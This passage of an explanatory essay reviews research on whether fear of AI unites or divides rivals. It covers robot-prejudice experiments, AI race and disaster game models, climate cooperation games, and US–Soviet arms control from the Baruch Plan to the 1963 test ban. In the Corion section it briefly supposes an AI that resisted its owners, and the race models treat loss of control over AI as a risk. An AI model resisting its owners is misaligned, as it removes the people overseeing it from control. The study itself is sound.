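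Their last study replaced the boxes with pairs of circles, one for "you" and one for "humanity", with varying overlap. The 607 participants included many Black and Hispanic Americans. Those who read about robots chose circles with more overlap and rated outgroups 5.2 points higher out of 100. The effects were similar for white, Black and Hispanic participants. But the text about robots gave participants a strong hint, telling them to "Consider how you might feel about other humans" as robots spread. It also mentioned robots marrying people and running for office, shortly before participants rated immigrants and others as in-laws and politicians. They were probably still thinking about robots when they gave those ratings, even though robots were no longer on the page.

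Combining their results, Jackson and colleagues estimated the reduction in prejudice at *d* = 0.26 and found it about as large across income levels and political groups. They also note that robots reduced prejudice even when the materials did not present them as a threat, as in the bonus game. Their results therefore support the idea that AI could unite people as a contrast more than as a common enemy. However, the effect is clearest while people are comparing humans with robots or have just been told to imagine doing so, and evidence from the essay study is discouraging about whether it lasts beyond that.

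### Evidence that robots divide people

The research most similar to the news-article experiment had the opposite result. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports eight studies of whether people who feel threatened by robots are less willing to help others. An earlier version, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024), describes the experiments in detail.

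For one of them, the researchers adapted the two news articles from Jackson and colleagues. They asked 400 people on Credamo, a Chinese survey platform, to read one of the articles, name a person from their ingroup or an outgroup, and say how willing they would be to help that person. Readers of the threatening article were less willing than readers of the other article to help someone from an outgroup (an average score of 3.76, compared with 4.26), but just as willing to help someone from their ingroup. Based on the spread of the scores, *d* for the outgroup is about 0.29, which is similar in size to the pooled effect in the earlier paper but in the opposite direction.

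| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 323 | 400 |
| Robot article | Robots are taking more human jobs | Robots will take human jobs and threaten people |
| Comparison article | The rise of automation is largely a myth | Robots are unlikely to take jobs |
| Task just after reading | None reported | Rating how threatening robots are |
| Whom participants judged | Four outgroups in general | One person they had named |
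| What they were asked | Anxiety, acceptance as neighbours, resentment | Willingness to help |
| Effect on outgroups | Slightly less prejudice | Slightly less help |

Xu and colleagues note that many people in the ingroup condition of the 2025 study may have named someone very close to them, whom they would help whatever they had just read. So the study can't show that robots make people favor their own group more. The study also had people think of an outsider as an outsider just before asking about help, which could have undone any sense of common humanity.

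The results of the other experiments were consistent with it, but none was strong alone. People who watched a video of capable robots were a little less helpful than those who watched clumsy ones, although the difference became uncertain once the researchers allowed for how much people had enjoyed the video. In a test at a university, 161 people wrote about robots as either a threat or helpers, then wrote a letter of encouragement to children in poor areas. Those who had written about the threat wrote letters about 40 percent shorter. Letter length is a better measure than asking people whether they would help, because writing takes effort, but the lengths varied so much that the true difference could be far smaller.

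The largest samples in the paper add less evidence than their size suggests. In a 2017 European survey of 27,901 people, Xu and colleagues found that people who felt more threatened by robots tended to live in countries with less charitable giving, but the correlations were only −0.06 and −0.13 on two versions of the threat measure. The giving figure was an average for each country, and it correlated at 0.81 with national income. The researchers controlled for income, but country averages are weak evidence about whether a person who feels threatened gives less.

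Other research on automation and immigrants is also mostly pessimistic. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 people. In seven of them, which used existing surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who worried more about automation also viewed immigrants more negatively. This remained true after controlling for political ideology and for worries about unions, inflation and companies moving jobs abroad (Association for Psychological Science, *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*), so a general fear of losing work doesn't seem to fully explain the link.

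In their last study, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz asked participants to imagine a company that had to cut costs through layoffs. Some read that the company was restructuring, others that it was bringing in technology to do many of its workers' tasks. Participants then decided what percentage of each group of workers to lay off, and they chose a larger share of immigrants when the cause was automation. Since both versions involved layoffs, something about automation itself must explain the difference. The decision was imaginary, like the bonuses in the treasurer game, but here machines increased discrimination.

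People whose jobs are at risk from automation may also become hostile to foreigners without thinking about machines. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, matched about 2,000 American workers in a 2016 election survey with estimates of how easily computers could take over their jobs. Workers in riskier jobs were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose trade deals. The link weakened by about half when Wu accounted for education, party, nationalism and similar factors. Only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Wu argues that machines make a poor outside group because people like the convenience they bring and politicians can't offer an easy remedy such as a border wall. Wu compared different workers at a single point in time, so the data can't show that automation caused the hostility.

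Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether learning about automation would make people less opposed to immigration and trade. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes the experiments, in which she gave people evidence that automation put far more jobs at risk than immigration or trade did. Their views on immigration and trade stayed the same, and they were no more likely to support retraining for workers. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) quotes Zhang as writing that greater awareness of automation "did not decrease opposition to globalization". Her results count against the hope that this awareness would reduce hostility to foreigners, but they don't support the most pessimistic view either, because the information did not increase that hostility.

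Some of the evidence against Jackson and colleagues' conclusion comes from their own work. They compared 37 countries over 42 years and found that open prejudice had grown more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment had risen there. Many other things change in a country over four decades, so this is far from proof. But the comparison covers people who lived through automation, rather than people who read about it for a few minutes, as in the experiments.

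### A group or an economic force

Jackson and colleagues suggest that these results conflict because people can think of machines in two ways. They can see a humanoid robot on a factory floor as a member of another group, and compared with it, all the human workers have something in common. A self-checkout till seems more like a change in how the shop does business. It may make cashiers worry about who will get the remaining shifts, but it doesn't make customers feel more human.

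This distinction fits much of the evidence. The bonus game, which showed participants photographs of robots and described them as neighbours, reduced discrimination, while the layoff experiment, which described technology that would take over tasks, increased it. The workers in Wu's study faced a risk that most of them may not have noticed, and they saw nothing that resembled an outgroup. But none of these studies described the same machine to some people as a group and to others as an economic force, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. It also can't easily explain why two nearly identical pairs of news articles had opposite effects.

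AI in 2026 fits both descriptions. An office worker might talk to an assistant with a name and a voice, then learn that her company is cutting staff because of it. If Jackson and colleagues are right, the same technology could make her feel closer to other people and more suspicious of those who compete for her job. The suspicion is probably stronger between states that see AI as a prize.

Another explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that the earlier experiments made people notice robots without making them feel threatened. Some of their experiments support this. In their writing tasks, everyone thought about robots, either as a danger or as a help, so only the threat differed. In the bonus game, robots were present or absent and posed no obvious danger. The presence of robots may make humans seem more alike, while the threat from robots may make people protect themselves.

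That can't fully explain the reversal, because participants in both news-article experiments read that robots would take their jobs. Smaller differences may matter more than they seem to. The Chinese participants rated how threatening robots were before they answered questions about helping, so they had longer to think about the danger. They also had a specific person in mind, and someone may be happy to have immigrants in the neighbourhood but unwilling to give up an afternoon to help one. The studies also differed in country and year, and two experiments are too few to tell which of these differences reversed the result.

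### Losing a job and losing control

Almost all of these studies concern jobs, while Hinton and Reagan meant a danger to everyone. The difference matters because one person can keep their job while another loses theirs. If a warehouse replaces half its staff with robots, the remaining workers have a reason to compete with each other and with newcomers. Keeping control of a superintelligence is closer to the shared goals that Sherif thought could reconcile rivals.

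There is some evidence that fear for humanity doesn't unite people either. Xu and colleagues measured collective anxiety, which here meant worry about the future of humanity as a group. In several of their experiments, the threat from robots increased this anxiety, and more anxious people were less willing to help. The researchers also measured panhumanism, using overlapping circles much like those in the 2020 study, but it did not explain the results. They didn't manipulate anxiety separately from the threat to jobs, so the experiments don't show whether fear for humanity's survival alone would make people less helpful.

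Their explanation is that people facing a common danger help outsiders if they think there is enough for everyone, and look for scapegoats if they think there isn't. Passengers on a sinking ship, for example, are more likely to help strangers into a lifeboat when they can see plenty of empty seats. The explanation also requires people to feel equally exposed to the danger, but robots replace some workers long before others. This implies that a warning about AI may do more for cooperation if it comes with a remedy both sides could carry out. None of the experiments tested such a message.

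### When the machine seems human

The contrast version of the claim relies on AI seeming strange, but companies are building assistants that sound warm and understanding. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied how such machines affect people's opinion of other humans. They started from the known effect that people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one who was involved in a scandal, because they treat him as typical of the category. Kim and McGill reasoned that AI with emotional skills might seem human enough to affect the category "human" in the same way. Including AI in that category would lower people's opinion of humans, because people still think AI has much less of a mind than a person does.

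In one experiment, 280 people read an article that described AI as either good or poor at understanding emotions. They then rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0, a mere object, to 100, a fully developed human. Those who read about emotionally skilled AI rated AI higher than the other group did (41 versus 27), but rated the average person lower (78 versus 83). Participants next read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between a $25 Amazon gift card and a $25 Costco one for a prize draw. Among those who had read about emotionally skilled AI, 65 percent chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of the others.

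In another experiment, with 651 people, an AI's emotional skill mattered more than its intelligence. A virtual therapist made participants see other humans as colder and more mechanical, but a program that diagnosed diseases did not, even though participants also credited it with considerable ability to think. A friendly chatbot may therefore be less effective than an intelligent but unemotional one at making humans feel that they belong together.

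The effect reversed when the robot had abilities that no human has. Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of a robot that either danced, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or did parkour. When they described the robot as roughly human in its abilities, the dancing version lowered people's opinion of other humans. When they added that it could see infrared and X-rays, the dancing version raised it. The parkour version had no clear effect in either case. The results did not depend on how threatened people felt.

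This result is the best support here for comparing superintelligence to Reagan's aliens. But the difference was only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the participants were judging people in general. Someone whose opinion of humanity improves may think better of her own country and its rival by the same amount, and still prefer her own.

### From attitudes to cooperation

People who fear AI more don't necessarily want to restrict it more. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 Americans about an invented assistant called Corion. In some versions, Corion acted on its own. For example, it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. People who read these versions saw AI as slightly more harmful, but they were no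 more likely to support bans on advanced AI. Describing Corion as able to feel had no consistent effect on either attitude.

Yet in every one of these experiments, people who considered AI more harmful also tended to favor bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Those correlations don't show that frightening people about AI would win their support for limits. Pauketat and colleagues raised the fear a little, and support for limits did not rise. The danger from Corion was mild, though, and a description of an AI that resisted its owners might have changed people's views more.

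None of the experiments in this section measured whether Americans became more willing to cooperate with Chinese people, or Republicans with Democrats. Jackson and colleagues included left-wing and right-wing extremists among the groups in their sorting task, but reported only how many groups participants put with themselves. No participant had to give up an advantage on condition that a rival did the same. The outgroups were mainly immigrants and racial, religious or sexual minorities. Unlike a rival country with its own AI, these groups did not control the robots.

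## Models and laboratory games of a shared danger

Economists and game theorists study whether to give up an advantage in the hope that a rival will do the same, a choice that the robot experiments did not include. They use mathematical models and games that students play for real money. Most of the players care only about their own results, so this work can show whether a shared danger changes what rivals do even if they don't come to like each other.

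### When danger changes the best choice

In a slightly more detailed example than the earlier toy calculation, the danger depends on whether one state races or two. Each state chooses to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 15 and the other gets 4. If both race, each gets 7. Racing may also cause a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by 100, with probability *q* if one state races and *r* if both do. These payoffs are invented.

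If a state expects its rival to show restraint, it gets 10 by doing the same and 15 − 100*q* by racing, so restraint is better when *q* is above 5 percent. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 7 − 100*r* by racing too and 4 − 100*q* by showing restraint, because a disaster that its rival causes still hurts it. Racing is then better when *r* is less than 3 percentage points above *q*. The state can't remove the danger its rival creates, so it weighs only the danger it would add against the gain from racing.

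| Chance of disaster if one races, if both race | Both restrain | Racer, if only one races | Other state, if only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4% | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| 8%, 10% | 10 | 7 | −4 | −3 |
| 8%, 15% | 10 | 7 | −4 | −8 |

At 2 and 4 percent, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they may agree exactly on the danger and still race.

At 8 and 10 percent, the two states are in an assurance game, so each state's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *t*, its expected payoff is 10*t* − 4(1 − *t*) from restraint and 7*t* − 3(1 − *t*) from racing. Restraint is therefore at least as good when *t* is 25 percent or more. That threshold is low, but it depends on the invented payoffs. If the payoff from racing alone were 17 instead of 15, the threshold would be 50 percent.

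When the danger is 8 percent with one racer and 15 percent with two, restraint is better whatever the other state does, so trust no longer matters. A single racer is no more dangerous here than in the assurance game, but a second racer adds 7 points of danger instead of 2. This difference affects which warnings about AI might work. A government has little reason to hold back if it believes its rival will build a dangerous machine anyway. It has more reason if it believes competition itself makes the machine dangerous, for example because both sides skip safety tests to save time.

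### When only one side is afraid

The two states may also disagree about the danger. Suppose State A believes the figures are 8 and 10 percent, while State B believes they are 2 and 4. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it expects −3 from racing and −4 from restraint. A's fear then doesn't change the outcome, even if its estimates are correct.

If A believes the figures are 8 and 15 percent, it will restrain itself even though B races. B then expects 13, its best possible result. A would like to convince B of the danger, but B has reason to doubt A's warning, since a state that secretly planned to race would say the same thing.

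Even two frightened states may race if neither knows the other is frightened. At 8 and 10 percent, a state that thinks only a frightened rival would hold back must see at least a 25 percent chance that its rival is frightened before it holds back itself. Each side therefore needs some evidence of how the other sees the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, analysed a similar problem for two companies. Each company advances its technology until it decides to stop for good, and disaster strikes as if the leading company had crossed an unknown threshold. When the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if its rival stops too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, they stop by a definite point.

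Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. In an equilibrium, neither company can do better by changing only its own behaviour. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, both stopping immediately and racing to disaster are equilibria. As trust becomes high, the chance that two rational companies race forever becomes very small.

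If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, a race can sustain itself forever. Better monitoring speeds up that news, but at intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement may make matters worse before larger ones help. Each company prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, so both may keep racing.

### What race models assume

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, in large part because their models make different assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds AI first, and its safety level is the probability that all goes well.

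The model includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If skill also ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, the model's formula gives two teams a 50 percent chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and no chance at 0.5. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent at an enmity of 1 and 60 percent at 0.5.

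So warmer feelings between rivals could reduce the danger even if nobody changed their estimate of it. In the worked example too, a state that valued losing the race at 8 instead of 4 would no longer have a reason to race if its rival raced, though it might still want to race if its rival held back. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. The model therefore leaves out the kind of disaster that Hinton and others expect to bring states together, one so bad that winning hardly matters.

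In some newer models, states also have reason to race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) covers artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone therefore always loses security, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for disaster, so it can't show whether the prospect of one would deter states from racing.

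*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include a disaster, and reaches the bleaker conclusion that when the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the disaster has no effect on whether a player races. The worked example gives the same result in a special case. If one racer is as dangerous as two, and a state is sure that its rival will race, the expected harm from disaster is the same whether or not the state races, so it doesn't affect the state's decision. The result is much less convincing where a state could lower the danger by holding back.

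*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

Others reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the usual case for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma but dispute its premises. They think racing increases several risks, may bring smaller gains than its supporters expect, and makes opponents more likely to race.

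In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to find where one kind of game turns into the other. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, which means developing AI more slowly but with no risk of losing control of it. One state wins even if both pause. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the researchers based on surveys of AI researchers.

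Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and a small lead usually decides the race. By the model's formulas, both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever they expect the other to do. A leader who thinks human extinction is only twice as bad as victory is good would therefore need to trust the other side to pause.

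The outcome changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses regardless of what the other state does, since it will probably win anyway. The state behind races regardless of what the leader does, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. The two states choose differently even though they agree completely about the danger. Different beliefs about the danger, which Roussel and colleagues did not model, would make agreement even harder in cases like that of States A and B.

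In most of these models, the players choose once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and there is no danger until the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. After that, either company's technology can cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

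Whether the companies race depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which racing from the edge of safety exposes them to disaster. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace together. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria. This middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it exists only because each company's progress lowers the other's profits. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

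Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If companies learn of each other's progress only when a product comes out, one that cheats can build a lead before the other reacts, so in much of the middle zone a safe pace lasts only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found almost the opposite: teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. With two fully hostile teams, the 50 percent chance of disaster rises to 67 percent if both teams' capabilities are public. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, so knowing that a rival is close behind only encourages them to cut corners. The more recent model is probably the better guide for two governments that can watch each other for years.

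People in an experiment also responded strongly to what their rival did. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, a player could take a safe step or an unsafe one, which was 50 percent longer and paid more. A winner who had often taken unsafe steps might lose all their earnings, with a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

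Raising that maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. But in a level race, if the opponent had just played unsafe, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times higher odds of switching to unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result depended on which other factors the researchers included. They planned neither analysis in advance. As in an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment is better evidence about rivalry than about a shared danger.

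### Paying to avoid a common loss

In experiments about climate change, every player faces the danger. These experiments are public-goods games, in which each player can pay for something that benefits the whole group, including those who pay nothing.

How much people pay depends on the chance of loss, as Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) found in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund fell short of €120, each student had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing whatever money they had left.

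A student who paid the fair share of €20 in a successful group could keep the other €20. In a group where nobody paid, a student could expect to keep €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. The group was clearly better off reaching the target only at 90 percent. Five of ten groups reached it at that level, and most of the others came close. One of ten succeeded at 50 percent, and none at 10 percent.

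The students therefore took the danger seriously when it was large, which is encouraging for people who hope that fear of AI will change behaviour. But half the groups failed, even though nobody doubted the 90 percent figure and success would have left them with five times as much money on average as paying nothing. Most estimates of the danger from AI are also well below 90 percent.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found a more serious obstacle to cooperation, which collapsed when the players did not know where the danger point was. Groups nearly always avoided a disaster when they knew how much they had to contribute, and uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference.

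Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured this effect more precisely in a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each student lost €15. The danger point, the number of chips needed to avoid this loss, always averaged 150, but its possible range varied. The students first announced what they intended to give, then made one real contribution, which did not have to match the announcement.

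The width of the range determines whether a student gains by buying one chip fewer. Suppose a group is about to buy enough chips to be safe even if the danger point is at the top of the range. A student who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, after losing the €0.05 it would have earned her. If the range is 10 chips wide, this adds a 1 in 10 chance of losing €15, an average cost of €1.50, so she should buy the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average cost is only €0.75, so she does better to keep her money. All ten students have the same incentive, and saving becomes the better choice for each of them once the range is wider than 15.8 chips.

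| Possible danger point | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The students contributed more than the theory predicts for wide ranges, since many still bought the cheap chips, but not enough to avoid the loss.

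A warning partway through a game that narrows the range where the danger point could lie may help, though not dependably. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Most groups knew only that the danger point lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, which did not rescue cooperation. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132. These groups contributed more and faced a lower risk of disaster, but the reduction in risk was not reliable.

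This counts against the idea that a vague but frightening danger will bring rivals together on AI. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, and no warning so far has narrowed the range to anywhere near 10 percent. A government can tell itself that one more advance is probably safe, much as a student can decide that one chip won't matter. A frightening incident would show that AI can cause harm, but not how much further development is safe.

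But cooperation can be possible even when the danger point is unknown. The companies in *Racing to Ruin* don't know where theirs is, but they can still stop if they trust each other and can see each other's actions. Barrett and Dannenberg's students, by contrast, each contributed only once and had no chance to respond to anyone who broke a pledge.

### From students to states

The sums in these games were small. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could lose €15, and a separate €20 that they couldn't spend on chips meant nobody ended up out of pocket. A government that feared for its country's survival might act much more cautiously, but it would also give up far more by letting a rival win. Experiments with students can't show which of these pressures would be stronger.

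The games are better evidence about incentives. Students from the same university avoided disaster in eight groups out of ten when they knew the danger point, and in none when they knew only that it lay within a range 20 chips wide. The students had no history of conflict and no voters to please, so hostility can't explain the failures. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski later added a little political structure by dividing groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three, though these had no armies or AI industries.

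Unlike the students, states can inspect each other, negotiate for years and punish cheating. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a way to enforce cooperation when fear of the danger isn't enough. The US and China also have only each other to watch at the front of the AI race, whereas each student had to rely on nine others.

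The students had an easier task in one respect, though, because the experimenter told everyone the size of the loss and the range in which the danger point lay, and nobody had reason to suspect a trick. The United States and China have no third party that both trust, so Chinese officials may see an American warning about superintelligence as an attempt to slow China down.

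## Rival states facing a shared danger since 1945

Soviet leaders had a similar suspicion in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting the technology under international control. The proposal failed. Yet over the next four decades, mostly while they were still enemies, the two governments restricted nuclear tests, tried to keep other countries from getting the bomb, helped eradicate smallpox and joined a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

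### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), appealed openly to a common human identity. He addressed the delegates as "My Fellow Citizens of the World", told them they represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments, and said they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". But he didn't expect fear to be enough, because the terror of new weapons had never stopped people from using them.

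Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. An earlier State Department report had left out penalties for violators to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Baruch added penalties and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

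The order of the steps was a bigger problem than the penalties. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans gave up little until later, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the episode that looks for lessons about AI. The United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected at the time that the Soviets had only "two cards" to play (American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress) and that the plan required them to show both first.

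Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb, so Gromyko's plan, like Baruch's, left the first big risk to the other side.

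The American and Soviet governments also saw the danger differently. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin showed little fear of the bomb or of an arms race, and that many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. The American public wanted safety without giving up much for it. In October 1945, 67 percent supported an agreement among the major powers never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent supported international control through the Security Council. A month earlier, about 70 percent had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought the country couldn't keep the secret for long.

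On 7 November 1946, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed in a telegram to Stalin that the Soviet Union call for permanent international inspection. Stalin approved the idea two days later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which analyses their telegrams, is sceptical that this was a missed opportunity. The Americans had been attacking the Soviet position for its silence on inspection, and Stalin wanted to deny them any political gain from their atomic monopoly. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build his own bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

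On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main demands by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, in *Creating the Postwar World*). The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

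Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have given foreigners access that Moscow considered a mortal danger. Even if both governments had sincerely wanted control, they could still have failed to find a level of inspection that satisfied Washington and that Moscow could tolerate.

### From the Cuban crisis to the test ban

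Governments' nuclear tests endangered their own citizens as well as their rival's through fallout. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected. It contaminated about 5,000 square miles and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Protests spread around the world, and President Eisenhower worried that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

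The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 and began to negotiate a permanent ban, but they couldn't agree on how to check compliance. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States soon followed.

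In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. If shared fear can make rivals cooperate, it should have done so then. On the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he wrote to Kennedy that he wanted to continue exchanging views about disarmament. In his reply, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kennedy suggested that "as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress". He gave priority to a test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons.

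Two months after coming close to war, the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow each year. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had offered to accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number the negotiator had mentioned was between eight and ten. The Soviets would accept no more than three, while Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five, and the two governments could not close the remaining gap of two or three.

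Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev's explanation, from his memoirs, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". So the obstacle of 1946 remained, and the fear of war may even have strengthened it, since a government that expects to be attacked has more reason to hide its weaknesses.

The first agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, made on 20 June 1963, provided for a direct communications link between the United States and the Soviet Union, the hotline, for emergencies. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963) made each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory. Neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and either could check that the line worked by sending a message.

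Ten days earlier, Kennedy had given a speech that is probably the best example of a leader appealing to common humanity just before a successful agreement. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) said the two peoples shared a small planet: "We all breathe the same air. We all cherish our children's future." He promised not to resume tests in the atmosphere unless another country did so first. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and Burr and Montford credit both the speech and secret messages between the leaders with easing tensions.

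But Kennedy also said in that speech that hostile nations could be trusted to keep only those treaty obligations "which are in their own interest". The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, met this standard. It forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without entering the other's territory. It allowed underground tests, the only kind for which a ban would have required inspectors. The Americans had proposed similar partial bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the idea predated the Cuban crisis, though the crisis may have helped persuade Khrushchev to accept it.

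Both governments also had third countries in mind. Kennedy hoped to slow China's nuclear programme, and Khrushchev worried about a West German bomb. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, by then a bitter rival of Moscow, by casting it as a country that refused to cooperate. Kennedy had Harriman sound out the Soviets about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. Any common enemy that brought the superpowers together was another group of humans, and the treaty widened the split between Moscow and Beijing. Sherif had refused to repeat his common-enemy experiment because he feared this kind of result.

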